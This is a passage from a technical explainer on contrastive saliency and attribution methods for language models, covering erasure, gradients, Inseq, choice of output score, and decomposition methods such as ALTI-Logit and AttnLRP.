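Liang and colleagues apply the ratio idea to modern language models. They run the model once on the original prompt and once with all the tokens under study masked together, then pass the measured difference back through every operation. Attention is the hard part because it multiplies weights by values, and masking changes both. Their rule splits the joint effect equally between weights and values. They explain the log-probability of a whole fixed response, with no foil, but the arithmetic would be the same for a logit difference.

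The evidence that these methods cope better is encouraging but comes from different settings. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tested small recurrent networks in which the experimenter could set how flat the response became, and found that flattening affected integrated gradients much less than gradient × input. *GrAInS* (2025) uses integrated gradients with a contrastive objective, which compares a preferred answer with a dispreferred one, to pick the tokens through which to steer a model. The method uses them partly because ordinary gradients can shrink when a model is confident, even at a token that is critical to the decision.

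Liang and colleagues compared their method with six others on Qwen3-8B by removing tokens and recording how much the response's score fell. Their method had the best average on 10 of 13 tasks. In the other three, the model had to retrieve two, four or eight separate keys from a long text. Assigning tokens credit that adds up to the correct total therefore does not guarantee the best ranking of those tokens.

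### What the scores cost

A forward pass runs the model from input to output, and a backward pass computes the gradients of one output number with respect to all the inputs at once. The number of passes depends on the length of the input, n, and on the number of foils, k:

| Method | Passes for one foil | Passes for k foils |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, k backward |
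| Input erasure | n + 1 forward | n + 1 forward |
| Integrated gradients with m steps | m forward, m backward | m forward, k × m backward |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, k backward |

Erasure takes only seven forward passes for the six words of "Can you stop the dog from". For the agent transcripts that Tan and colleagues studied, which have about 12,000 tokens each, erasure would take about 12,000 forward passes, while gradients would still need one forward and one backward pass. Running erased inputs in batches saves time but not computation. Integrated gradients can require the most computation for short inputs. Examples in Inseq's documentation use 100 steps for one sentence and 500 for another.

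Yin and Neubig left erasure out of an experiment with 10,000 foils per target because of the computation it requires. However, the number of forward passes their erasure formula needs depends on the length of the input, not the number of foils. Each pass yields logits for the entire vocabulary, so if these are stored, n + 1 passes for an n-token input give the contrastive scores for every possible foil. With a 30-token sentence and 10,000 foils, erasure needs 31 forward passes, while gradients, computed in the usual way, need 10,000 backward passes.

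Because gradients take only a single backward pass to compute, they are also practical for studying a model's internal layers. In *Inseq*, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) computed gradients at the layers inside GPT-2 to find where the model stores facts, using pairs such as "Paris" and "Rome" after a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower. The averages over 1,000 statements closely matched earlier results from a technique that takes more computation, which corrupts the input and then restores one internal state at a time. The gradient method lacks that technique's causal guarantees because it only estimates the effect of changing an internal state, without making the change.

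### Scoring a translation

At each step, a translation model takes as input the source sentence and the part of the translation it has already generated. Yin and Neubig apply the same three formulas to each text separately. For the gradient methods, they take the gradient of the logit difference once with respect to the source embeddings and once with respect to the embeddings of the partial translation. For erasure, they blank out a token in one text and leave the other unchanged.

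Their first example is a French translation of "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today". The model has written "J'ai commandé un nouveau vase et" and continues with "il". English "it" has no gender, but French uses "il" for masculine nouns and "elle" for feminine ones. The English word "vase" receives weight in both the ordinary and the contrastive explanation. With "elle" as the foil, the French words "nouveau vase" also stand out, and the masculine adjective "nouveau" shows the noun's gender.

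In three more examples the ordinary scores missed evidence in the French text:

- "You cannot bring your dog here" needs a French word for "your", and the model chose the polite "votre". Ordinary scores highlighted only English words, which cannot settle the matter because "your" is both polite and familiar. With the familiar "ton" as the foil, the polite forms "Vous" and "pouvez" in the partial translation stood out.
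- In "I liked school because I learned a lot there", the model chose the imperfect "apprenais" for "learned". With "ai" as the foil, which would have started a different past tense, the earlier imperfect "aimais" became salient.
- A sentence with two notebooks has the French word "carnet" for the first one. The model used "carnet" again for the second, and the earlier "carnet" became salient only with "ordinateur" (computer) as the foil.

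In all three cases, the source sentence helps determine what the word should mean, and the partial translation determines which of several acceptable forms fits. Most of the source's contribution is common to both forms, so it tends to cancel in the contrastive score. These are hand-picked examples from one family of translation models, scored with gradient × input, and Yin and Neubig do not report how often the pattern holds.

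### The Inseq toolkit

Inseq is an open-source Python library that computes saliency scores for models that generate text. It works with most generative models in Hugging Face's Transformers library, both ordinary language models and translation models with a separate source text. Version 0.7.0 came out on 2 February 2026, according to Gitpedia's *Inseq*. The project's package page, Inseq's *Intepretability for Sequence Generation Models*, now lists version 0.7.1, which runs on Python 3.10 to 3.13.

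A user of the library chooses a scoring method, such as gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or occlusion, and separately chooses the output function to explain. For a contrastive explanation, the user chooses a contrastive function and supplies a second text that contains the foil. In the package page's example, GPT-2 scores "The manager went home because he was sick", and the contrasting text has "she" in place of "he". The foil has no effect on methods that only read the model's attention weights, because they don't use an output score.

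Inseq's default display for gradient methods does not show which tokens favour the foil, even if the user asked for gradient × input. According to Inseq's tutorial, the display takes the L2 norm of each token's scores (the square root of the sum of their squares) and rescales the results to add up to one, which removes the signs. For a token with gradient (3, −3) and embedding (1, 1), the gradient × input score is 0, but the norm is about 4.2 before rescaling. Choosing "sum" as the way to combine the numbers restores the signed score.

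Alignment between the two texts also matters, because only at the first position where they differ does the comparison involve two words in the same context. After "he" and "she", Inseq compares the probability of "was" following one pronoun with its probability following the other, which reflects the effect of the pronoun. If the texts split into different numbers of tokens, the user can specify which positions to compare. The tutorial warns that contrasts between words that may split differently, such as "helpless" and "helpful", remain an open research question.

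The third detail is that "contrast" can refer to outputs or inputs, and Inseq's *Step Functions* documents a setting for each. With the input setting, the same function compares one token's probability under two contexts, so the input changes but there is no foil.

A study by Sarti and colleagues shows how much the order of operations matters. They gave a Turkish-to-English model the sentence "O bir ...", with each of 49 occupations in the gap. Turkish "o" can mean "he" or "she", and the model chose "she" only 5 times. To contrast the pronouns, they made one map of L2 norms for "she" and another for "he" and subtracted them, the operation that failed for "stop" in the toy model. The difference in probability between the pronouns correlated with the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics (−0.44), but the subtracted scores of the occupation word did not (−0.00 for the gradient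 and −0.01 for gradient × input).

But only the occupation changed from one sentence to the next, so it must have caused the changes in probability. The subtracted maps missed this, probably because an occupation can push towards "he" about as hard as it pushes away from "she", so the two norms are nearly equal and cancel. A single map of the difference between the two outputs would have avoided the problem.

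Sarti and colleagues advise against using Inseq's explanations in high-risk settings or showing them to end users, because researchers still dispute how faithful such methods are. The toolkit makes it easy to compare methods but has no built-in test of whether any of them is faithful to the model.

Inseq offers two functions for contrasting a target with a foil. One subtracts their logits, as Yin and Neubig did, and the other subtracts their probabilities. Inseq's examples use the probability difference, and the two functions do not in general give the same scores.

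## Which output score to explain

Inseq's two contrastive functions are part of a wider choice. A saliency method explains one number, and researchers mostly use one of four: the target's raw logit, its probability, the logarithm of that probability (the log-probability), or the logit difference between target and foil. In the toy model, logits of 7 for "barking", 5 for "walking" and 4 for "crying" give probabilities of about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Gradient × input then gives these scores, with Inseq's two functions in the last two rows:

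| Score to explain | Value | stop | dog | from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "barking" | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability of "barking" | 0.844 | 0.193 | 0.106 | 0 |
| Log-probability of "barking" | −0.170 | 0.228 | 0.126 | 0 |
| Probability of "barking" minus probability of "crying" | 0.802 | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0 |
| Logit of "barking" minus logit of "crying" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The top word is "from", "stop" or "dog", depending on the row. Inseq's two functions score "stop" differently. It adds 1 to the logits of both "barking" and "crying", so its score under the logit difference is 0. Its score under the probability difference is 0.183, because "stop" takes probability away from "walking" and most of that goes to "barking", the likelier of the other two. The second score therefore depends on "walking", which isn't one of the two words being compared.

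The choice of score also matters in real models. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) had OLMoE-1B-7B answer 120 questions and used integrated gradients to rank the prompt tokens by their contribution to each generated token. The rank correlation was 0.57 between the logit and log-probability rankings, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between probability and log-probability. Numerical error may explain part of the disagreement. On 60 of these questions, the attribution scores missed their required total by a median of 47% to 121%, depending on the number of integration steps.

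Integrated gradients can rank input tokens differently for probability and log-probability, even though one score is just the logarithm of the other. At any single input, the gradients of the two scores differ only by the factor p_t, the probability being explained. This factor is the same for every input token, so gradient × input ranks the tokens identically for both scores. But integrated gradients averages gradients over a path, and p_t changes along it. In the toy model, this changes the order of two words. The attribution for "dog" is slightly higher than for "stop" with log-probability (0.47 vs. 0.46) and slightly lower with probability (0.25 vs. 0.26).

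### The offset in a raw logit

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by e^c, which cancels:

e^(z_t + c) / Σ e^(z_s + c) = e^c e^(z_t) / (e^c Σ e^(z_s)) = p_t

Logits of −93, −95 and −96 give exactly the same predictions as logits of 7, 5 and 4, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. A raw logit therefore combines a real preference with an arbitrary offset, and a method that divides the logit among the input tokens divides the offset among them too.

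The offset can also be part of a single input word's score. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, point out that adding the same amount to every class's weight for one input feature changes that feature's score without changing any prediction. In the toy model, every verb has the weights (2, 2) for "from". If we replace them all with (0, 0), the probabilities stay the same, but the ordinary score of "from" drops from 4 to 0. With a full vocabulary, removing the offset would leave the part of the word's influence that separates verbs ending in "-ing" from all other words.

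*Every Component Is a Lookup* reports an experiment in which the offset reversed the ranking of tokens. GPT-2's raw logits for the target tokens were around −100. Relevance propagation passes an output score back through the layers so that the tokens' shares add up to it, and here the total was negative in 99.5% of cases. The rankings were tested by zeroing the tokens' embeddings one after another, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring tokens. A sentence counted as a success if the target's probability fell more when the highest-scoring tokens went first, which happens about half the time with a random ranking. AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, succeeded on 6% of sentences when it started from the raw logit and on 99% when it started from a corrected one.

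The correction subtracts the average logit of the whole vocabulary, z̄, which shifts with the offset. Where the task supplies a foil, the logit difference also removes the offset, without any averaging. The centred logit is itself a contrast, because z_t − z̄ equals the average of z_t − z_s over every token s in the vocabulary. In the toy model, the centred logit is 0.67 for "stop", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "from". But the average weights every token equally, including tens of thousands to which the model gives almost no probability.

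### The contrast inside a log-probability

A log-probability has no arbitrary offset. In log p_t = z_t − log Z, where Z is the sum of all the exponentials, as before, adding a constant to every logit raises z_t and log Z by the same amount, so the constant cancels. The foil's log-probability contains the same log Z, so the difference between the two log-probabilities equals the logit difference. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses this to relate the logit difference to the training loss, which for a single token is its negative log-probability. The logit difference is how much lower the loss would be if the correct token were the target instead of the foil.

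The log Z term also puts a contrast into the log-probability of the target alone. Its gradient is

∇ log Z = (1/Z) Σ e^(z_s) ∇z_s = Σ p_s ∇z_s

Since the probabilities add up to 1, ∇z_t is the same as Σ p_s ∇z_t. Putting the two together gives

∇ log p_t = ∇z_t − Σ p_s ∇z_s = Σ p_s (∇z_t − ∇z_s)

Each bracket is the gradient of the logit difference between the target and a foil token s. So the gradient of the target's log-probability is the average of these gradients over every token s in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability of s. The term for the target itself is zero.

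In the toy model, the contrast with "walking" gives "stop" a score of 2, which is multiplied by the probability of "walking" (0.114) to get 0.228. The contrast with "crying" gives "dog" a score of 3, which is multiplied by the probability of "crying" (0.042) to get 0.126. "From" gets 0 because it doesn't distinguish any of the verbs.

Ordinary saliency is thus already contrastive when it explains a log-probability, and the target's strongest rival usually dominates the contrast. Yin and Neubig computed their ordinary scores from the target's logit, so part of the improvement from their contrastive scores may come from removing effects shared by all tokens, which using a log-probability would also have removed. Naming a foil still helps when someone wants to know, for example, why the model preferred "barking" to "crying". The explanation should highlight "dog", but saliency for the log-probability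 ranks "stop" above "dog" because "walking" is a stronger rival than "crying".

Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) used the foil's loss to get something close to a pairwise contrast in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*. To explain why an image classifier predicted "spoonbill" rather than "flamingo", they took the gradient of the loss the classifier would have if "flamingo" were the right answer. This loss is the foil's negative log-probability. The resulting map highlighted the spoonbill's neck. In the toy model, the same calculation with "crying" as the foil gives "dog" 2.874 and "stop" −0.228, close to the pairwise scores of 3 and 0. The two methods' scores get closer as the target's probability increases.

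### Wang and Wang's result and its reproduction

Wang and Wang worked out the weighted average for image classifiers. Earlier methods had contrasted a class with the plain average of the other classes or with the runner-up alone. On a set of 200 bird species, subtracting the average left a map that was almost the same as the ordinary one. The runner-up contrast ignores every other candidate, and its maps for the two likeliest classes are exact negatives of each other. Wang and Wang instead weighted each rival by its share of the probability that the target leaves over, α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t). They proved that for gradient methods this is equivalent to explaining the target's probability. In the notation used here,

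∇ log p_t = (1 − p_t) Σ α_s (∇z_t − ∇z_s), summed over all s other than t

One backward pass is therefore enough, however many classes there are.

Wang and Wang tested the idea by slightly changing the pixels of 50,000 photographs in the direction that each kind of map indicated. Across nine networks, the weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the accuracy the most, while raising the logit did not reliably increase either. In another test, they blurred everything in a bird photograph except the parts that a map marked as favouring the second most likely species. On average, that species' share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 0.290 to 0.406 with the ordinary maps and to 0.776 with the weighted ones. They conclude that maps computed from the logit are better at locating the object, while those computed from the probability are better at showing what distinguishes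 the classes.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments and got similar numbers. In the blurring test, the second species' share rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the ordinary maps and to 0.759 with the weighted ones. Their heatmaps looked different, with much larger negative areas than the originals. They also found errors in the published equation for the pixel nudges, and Wang and Wang told them that the limit on the nudges was 0.003, not the published 0.001. On vision transformers, which are closer in architecture to language models, one standard mapping method produced mostly nonsense, while another that follows the attention weights worked better.

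Their main criticism is that the tests favour the method. Every test measures the change in a class's probability, so maps computed from the probability unsurprisingly do better than maps computed from the logit. They also note that researchers had been computing gradients from the probability for years, so they see Wang and Wang's contribution as explaining what this practice means. That explanation is algebraic and also holds for language models, but the experiments cover only images.

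### When the model is already sure

The factor (1 − p_t) shrinks all log-probability scores as the model becomes more confident in the target. It is 0.5 when the target's probability is 0.5 and 0.001 when it is 0.999. Because the factor scales every input token's score equally, it doesn't change their order within one prediction, but it makes scores for different predictions hard to compare. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem when tracing predictions back to training data, and suggests using the log-odds, log(p_t / (1 − p_t)), instead. The gradient of the log-odds is the weighted contrast without the factor (1 − p_t). *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama-2, uses log-odds for a similar reason. Raising the probability from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 0.01 to the log-probability but 9.2 to the log-odds.

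When the model is confident, the gradient is also a poor guide to the total effect. In the toy model, the log-probability scores add up to 0.354, but zeroing all three words would make the verbs equally likely and lower the log-probability of "barking" by 0.929, from −0.170 to −1.099. DeltaTrace, the method of Liang and colleagues, makes the scores add up to the total effect by using the probabilities from both runs in the weighted average. Each rival's weight is proportional to the logarithmic mean of its two probabilities, (p − p′) / (log p − log p′). This raises the weight of "walking" from 0.114 to 0.229 and that of "crying" from 0.042 to 0.157. The scores become 0.457 for "stop" and 0.472 for "dog", which add up to 0.929.

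Even without the shrinking factor, the weighted contrast can make almost no difference when the model is confident. Eriksson and colleagues looked at photographs where the most likely class had an average probability of 0.985 and the second most likely was below 0.1. When they kept only the regions that favoured the most likely class, its probability was 0.981 with the ordinary maps and 0.979 with the weighted ones. They suggest that the many classes with tiny probabilities largely cancel one another out, and they found that the most likely class tends to have a much larger gradient than the others. Language models are often this confident about the next token, but a named foil keeps its full weight however improbable it is.

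### What a logit difference leaves out

A logit difference depends on only two tokens. Suppose the toy model had a fourth verb with a logit of 12. The probability of "barking" would fall to 0.0067 and that of "crying" to 0.0003, but the logit difference would still be 3 and the saliency scores would not change. The map would look like an explanation of why the model chose "barking", even though the model would almost never choose it. Reporting both probabilities next to the map prevents this misunderstanding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studies how models answer multiple-choice questions, recommends looking at probabilities as well as logits, partly because probabilities show how a token ranks against the whole vocabulary.

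Whether a word appears to help the target or only hurt the foil depends on the offset when the two logits are considered separately. Subtracting (0, 2) from every verb's weights for "dog" leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but "dog" then adds nothing to the logit of "barking" and lowers that of "crying" by 3, instead of raising the first by 2 and lowering the second by 1. Log-probabilities avoid this ambiguity. By gradient × input, "dog" adds 0.126 to the log-probability of "barking" and subtracts 2.874 from that of "crying". Nearly all of its score of 3 therefore comes from making "crying" less likely, since the probability of "barking" has little room to rise above 0.844.

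Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about a related false positive. Activation patching copies internal values from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another, to see which parts of the model matter. When the second prompt makes the foil likely, any patch that damages the model enough to flatten its predictions will make the foil less likely, and so appear to support the target. With erasure, if blanking out a word flattens the model's predictions, the target's lead over the foil shrinks and the word gets credit for that lead, regardless of its meaning.

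Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the target's and the foil's scores separately, but when measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most. Parts of a transformer add fixed amounts to the logits, and adding 2 to the target's logit raises the logit difference by 2 whatever the logit was before. The same addition can raise the target's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

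### Answers of several tokens

The log-probability of a longer answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt x and the answer so far. To contrast answer A with answer B, we subtract one sum from the other:

S = Σ log p(a_j | x, a_1 … a_(j−1)) − Σ log p(b_j | x, b_1 … b_(j−1))

Any opening tokens that the answers share cancel out of the difference in log-probability. At the first token where the answers differ, both still have the same context, so log Z also cancels and leaves a logit difference. After that, the contexts differ and each step has its own Z. The comparison then needs log-probabilities, because summing raw logits would add a new arbitrary offset at every step.

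GPT-2 splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", so its full contrast with "nurse" depends on both tokens. Suppose "nurse" has a probability of 0.3, " mat" has 0.2, and "ron" has 0.5 after " mat". Comparing only the first tokens gives log(0.3 / 0.2), or 0.41. But "matron" has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the full contrast is log(0.3 / 0.1), or 1.10. The other 0.69 comes from the 0.5 probability of "ron" after " mat".

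Longer answers tend to have lower total log-probabilities, so some methods divide by length. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) explains the sum, while *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) explains the average per token. Dividing by length only rescales the scores for a single answer, but it can reverse the preference between answers of different lengths. If A is one token with a log-probability of −2 and B is four tokens with a total of −3, A scores higher by 1 on the sum and B scores higher by 1.25 on the average. Only the difference between the sums equals the logarithm of how many times likelier one answer is than the other.

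*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) tests whether a translation model takes context into account. The model scores several translations that are identical except for one word, such as a pronoun, and passes if it gives the right one the highest probability. This is a sensible test, but the probability of the whole translation is a poor target for explaining the choice of pronoun, because it also depends on the words that follow. If "il est arrivé" becomes "elle est arrivé", the model will also give the masculine "arrivé" a lower probability because it doesn't agree with "elle". An explanation of the total would mix the reasons for choosing "il" with the reasons for that lower probability. Scoring the text only up to and including the pronoun avoids this.

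DeltaTrace also scores a span by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each prompt token gets a signed share that shows how much it supported or opposed the whole response, and one can sum the shares over a sentence or passage. To compare answer A with a foil B, one could run the method on both with the same tokens masked and subtract B's shares from A's. The differences would add up to the change that masking causes in the log-ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

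Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by the log-ratio of the response's probability with and without it. They calculate the probability without the token by averaging the response's probability over every token that could replace it, weighted by how well each one fits the rest of the prompt. The score therefore doesn't depend on an arbitrary filler such as the end-of-text token. It shows what made the response likely but, because it has no foil, doesn't show what made that response likelier than another.

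The shrinking factor also applies to a sum of log-probabilities. With gradient methods, each token's contribution is multiplied by one minus its probability, so the factor for a token with probability 0.5 is 500 times that for a token with probability 0.999. The explanation of a long answer therefore mostly concerns the few tokens to which the model gave lower probabilities. This may be what the reader wants, but a token that one word in the prompt made nearly certain will hardly affect the explanation.

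Finally, the earlier tokens of an answer are also inputs to the later ones. When Nguyen explained each generated token separately, 29% of the total attribution went to the model's own earlier output and 25% to the question. Someone debugging a false statement in a summary might wrongly conclude from this that the source document did not contribute to it. Nguyen's solution is to hold the earlier output fixed and divide the score among the prompt tokens only. This also changed which prompt tokens ranked highest, with only 56% of the top five staying the same on average.

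## Tracing the logit difference back through a transformer

In a real transformer, gradient × input scores seldom add up to the logit difference. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting heatmaps for Llama-3.2-1B as very noisy.

One cause is that gradients in a network with many nonlinear layers can vary erratically between almost identical inputs. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, attribute the noise in gradient × input to this problem, called gradient shattering. The other cause is the structure of a transformer layer. Each layer has an attention block, which brings information to a position from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. It also normalizes the numbers at each position by rescaling them to a standard spread.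 Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that gradient × input miscounts contributions in both the attention and the normalization.

### Why gradient × input miscounts

Suppose a position holds the numbers 3 and 1. Normalization subtracts their mean (2) and divides by their standard deviation (1), which gives 1 and −1. Let the output be the first number minus the second, which is 2. Changing either number slightly doesn't change the output, because any two numbers with the larger one first normalize to 1 and −1. Both gradients are zero, so both scores are zero and don't account for the output of 2.

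Ali and colleagues proved that passing the scores back through normalization multiplies their total by ε / (ε + variance), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With ε at 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, about a millionth of the total remains. Most language models normalize once more before they compute the logits, so the total can be close to zero after passing back through this final normalization, however large the logit difference.

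Attention causes the opposite error. For each position, the model compares a query vector from that position with a key vector from every position it can read. A softmax turns these comparisons into attention weights, and the block multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. The output is a product of quantities that all depend on the input, and gradient × input counts a product once for every factor, as it did with the logit difference 3ab, where each cue got a score of 3 although the total was only 3. According to Ali and colleagues, the error in an attention head is twice a covariance between the attention scores and the inputs, because the covariance is counted once for the queries and once for the keys. The error can be positive or negative, so some heads get too much weight in the explanation and others too little.

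Decomposition methods divide a model's output among the parts that produced it, using the values the model computed. When a step doesn't divide cleanly among its inputs, they treat part of it as a constant or split the result by a fixed rule. In the normalization example, holding the standard deviation at 1 turns the output into 3 − 1, so the scores are 3 and −1 and add up to 2. These scores explain a simplified version of the model, which matches the original on this input but would respond differently if the input changed.

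### A sum over the layers

Let h be the hidden state at the final position after the last layer, and let u_t and u_f be the target's and the foil's columns in the matrix that turns h into logits. Researchers call these columns unembedding vectors. Each logit is a dot product with h, so

z_t − z_f = h · (u_t − u_f)

Tan and colleagues start from this equation to explain the errors of their Qwen3 models. One direction in the last layer accounts for the entire difference between the two outputs, as in the classifiers that Jacovi and colleagues studied.

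In a transformer, each block adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The final hidden state is therefore the sum of the last token's embedding and everything the blocks wrote at that position. Taking the dot product of each term with u_t − u_f splits the logit difference exactly, provided the last normalization keeps the scale it had for this input. Here is an invented example with two layers and u_t − u_f = (1, −1):

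| Source | Vector added at the final position | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "from" | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Attention, layer 1 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Feed-forward, layer 1 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Attention, layer 2 | (3, 1) | 2 |
| Feed-forward, layer 2 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Sum | (7, 4) | 3 |

The first feed-forward block favours the foil. The second raises both logits equally, so it contributes nothing to the difference. The table doesn't show how much "dog" or "stop" contributed, because the attention blocks combine several words in the vectors they write. The methods below differ mainly in how they trace these contributions back to the input.

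### ALTI-Logit

Ferrando and colleagues trace the contributions with ALTI-Logit. For each layer, the method does the following:

1. It splits the attention block's output at the final position into one vector for each earlier position. With the attention weights and the normalization scale held constant, the output is a plain sum of such vectors.
2. It takes the dot product of each vector with the target's unembedding vector. This gives the number of logits that each position added to the target in that layer.
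3. It divides each position's logits among the input tokens, according to how much of each token that position contained when it entered the layer.

The third step is necessary because a position soon stops representing only its own token. ALTI-Logit assumes that each position's state after a layer is a weighted average of the positions' states before that layer. It estimates the weights from how much each position's vector contributed to the attention output. Suppose that after layer 1 the second position is ¼ the first token and ¾ its own, while the first position still contains only the first token. If layer 2 then makes the second position half the first position and half itself, the first token's share of it becomes ½ + ½ × ¼ = ⅝. Multiplying the layers' matrices of these weights does this calculation for all positions at once and gives the mixing matrix.

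In Ferrando and colleagues' example, a model is about to predict "time". In one layer, the second and third positions add 10 and 4 logits to "time". The word "upon" makes up ½ of the second position's state and ¼ of the third's, so its contribution in this layer is

10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 5 + 1 = 6

The other 8 logits go to the other input tokens. Adding up a token's contributions over all layers gives its final score.

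The contrastive score is again the target's score minus the foil's. If the same two positions added 8 and 4 logits to the foil, "upon" would contribute 8 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 5 to the foil's score, and its contrastive score would be 6 − 5 = 1. Subtracting the foil's logits from the target's first gives the same result, (10 − 8) × ½ + (4 − 4) × ¼ = 1, because the mixing matrix doesn't depend on the words being compared.

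That independence is also a weakness. If a position holds "keys" and "cabinet" in equal parts and adds 2 logits to "are" over "is", each word is credited with 1. The preference for "are" may have come entirely from "keys", while "cabinet" favoured "is", but a single set of proportions cannot represent this.

Because every step is a sum, researchers can stop at any level of detail. In "A report about the Impressionists has", ALTI-Logit shows layer by layer how "report" builds up GPT-2 Small's preference for "has" over "have". Ferrando and colleagues also looked at individual attention heads in sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the next word should be "Evelyn". In layers 10 and 11, the name "Evelyn" in the prompt raised the correct answer's logit through some heads and lowered it through others, so a single score for the name would show only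 the net effect.

ALTI-Logit gives each feed-forward block a score for what it added to the logit difference at the final position, but does not trace that contribution back to input tokens. The token scores therefore add up to the logit difference only together with the block scores. In the table above, the −1 from layer 1 would not be assigned to any word.

ALTI-Logit leaves out what feed-forward blocks add directly to the logit difference, and this can matter. A feed-forward block's output is a sum of learned vectors, each multiplied by how strongly the input activates it. Ferrando and colleagues found one such vector that raises the logits of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that", as in "William described this" followed by "movie" rather than "movies". Another raises the logits of plural nouns relative to singular ones after "these" or "those". The determiner clearly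 activates these vectors, but ALTI-Logit doesn't attribute any of their direct effect on the logits to it.

The method needs two forward passes and no backward pass, but the second forward pass requires custom code for each type of model. Arras and colleagues adapted it to the Llama family but not to BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, because BERT applies normalization after each block and the algorithm would have needed substantial redesign.

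### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces contributions through the feed-forward blocks. It starts with the logit difference at the output and passes it back one operation at a time. At each operation, it divides the amount assigned to each value, called its relevance, among the inputs that produced that value.

In a linear layer, each output z_j is a sum of contributions z_i w_ij, and LRP divides the output's relevance in proportion to them:

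R_i = Σ_j (z_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

Suppose contributions of 6 and −2 produce an output of 4, and this output has a relevance of 8. The first input gets 6/4 × 8 = 12 and the second gets −2/4 × 8 = −4, which add up to 8. If the layer also adds a constant, called a bias, the bias takes a share of the relevance that never reaches the input tokens. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero to check the code, because the token scores should then add up exactly to the starting relevance.

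An activation function applies a nonlinear function to a single number, and all the relevance of its output goes to that number. For the redundant cues in min(3, 3a + 3b), this rule gives each cue 1.5, as DeepLIFT does.

For transformers, Ali and colleagues added two rules to LRP, which treat the normalization scale and the attention weights as constants. Each attention head then becomes a linear layer, and all the relevance goes to the values. With both rules, relevance is conserved apart from the biases.

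But these rules give zero relevance to the query and key vectors that set the attention weights, so they explain what an attention head copied but not why it copied from that position. Suppose a head copies plural information from "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet" when the model chooses "are" over "is". "Keys" gets relevance for that information, but any word that helped direct the head to "keys" instead of "cabinet" gets none for doing so.

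### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to assign relevance to the attention weights. When two numbers are multiplied, AttnLRP gives each number half of the product's relevance. At the output of an attention head, it first divides the relevance among the positions in proportion to what each contributed, then gives half of each share to the attention weight and half to the value. The weight's half passes back through the softmax to the raw attention score, where AttnLRP splits it equally between query and key.

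The softmax is where relevance gets lost. If x_i is the raw score for position i, s_i its attention weight and R_i the relevance that has reached this weight, the raw score gets

x_i × (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j)

A head with raw scores of 2 and 0 has weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the second position's value vector is zero and the head's output has a relevance of 2, the first position's value and weight each receive 1. The first raw score then receives 2 × (1 − 0.88), or 0.24, and the second receives 0, so only 1.24 of the original 2 continues towards the input.

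Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss of relevance at the softmax. A softmax with N inputs produces weights of 1/N even when every input is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the input, and they let this part absorb relevance as a bias would. They also tried forcing the softmax to conserve relevance, using a question about how high an expedition climbed Mount Everest in 1922. The relevance scores grew to around 10¹⁵ and the heatmap looked like random noise, while AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4. The forced rules can assign relevance to a softmax input of zero, and the next backward step then divides by that zero.

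AttnLRP scores need not add up to the logit difference. Tan and colleagues note that, as a result, a heatmap can give an important token too little relevance without the missing amount appearing on an unimportant one.

The softmax rule also has an offset problem like the one with raw logits. Raising the two raw scores from 2 and 0 to 12 and 10 leaves the attention weights unchanged. The first raw score now gets a relevance of 12 × 0.119, about 1.43, and the second gets −1.19. The total is still 0.24, but AttnLRP assigns a large negative relevance to a position that contributed nothing to the output.

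*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a related flaw in the equal split: the relevances it assigns depend on the order of multiplication. Computing 2 × 3 × 4 as (2 × 3) × 4 gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while computing it as 2 × (3 × 4) gives 12, 6 and 6. Erasing any of the numbers changes the output by 24 in either order. The paper also compares two small image classifiers that share all their weights and differ only in the order of two matrix multiplications. They compute the same function, but the correlation between their AttnLRP scores is only 0.79.

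This test used attention without a softmax, because a softmax between the two multiplications would prevent reordering them. It therefore shows that AttnLRP's result depends on how the computation is written, but not how large the effect is in a language model. You et al. also compared both methods with erasure in BERT. Holding the attention weights constant agreed better with erasure on short movie reviews (correlation 0.52, against 0.22 for AttnLRP), and the two methods did about equally well on long ones. Other tests favour AttnLRP, and the ranking changes with the model.

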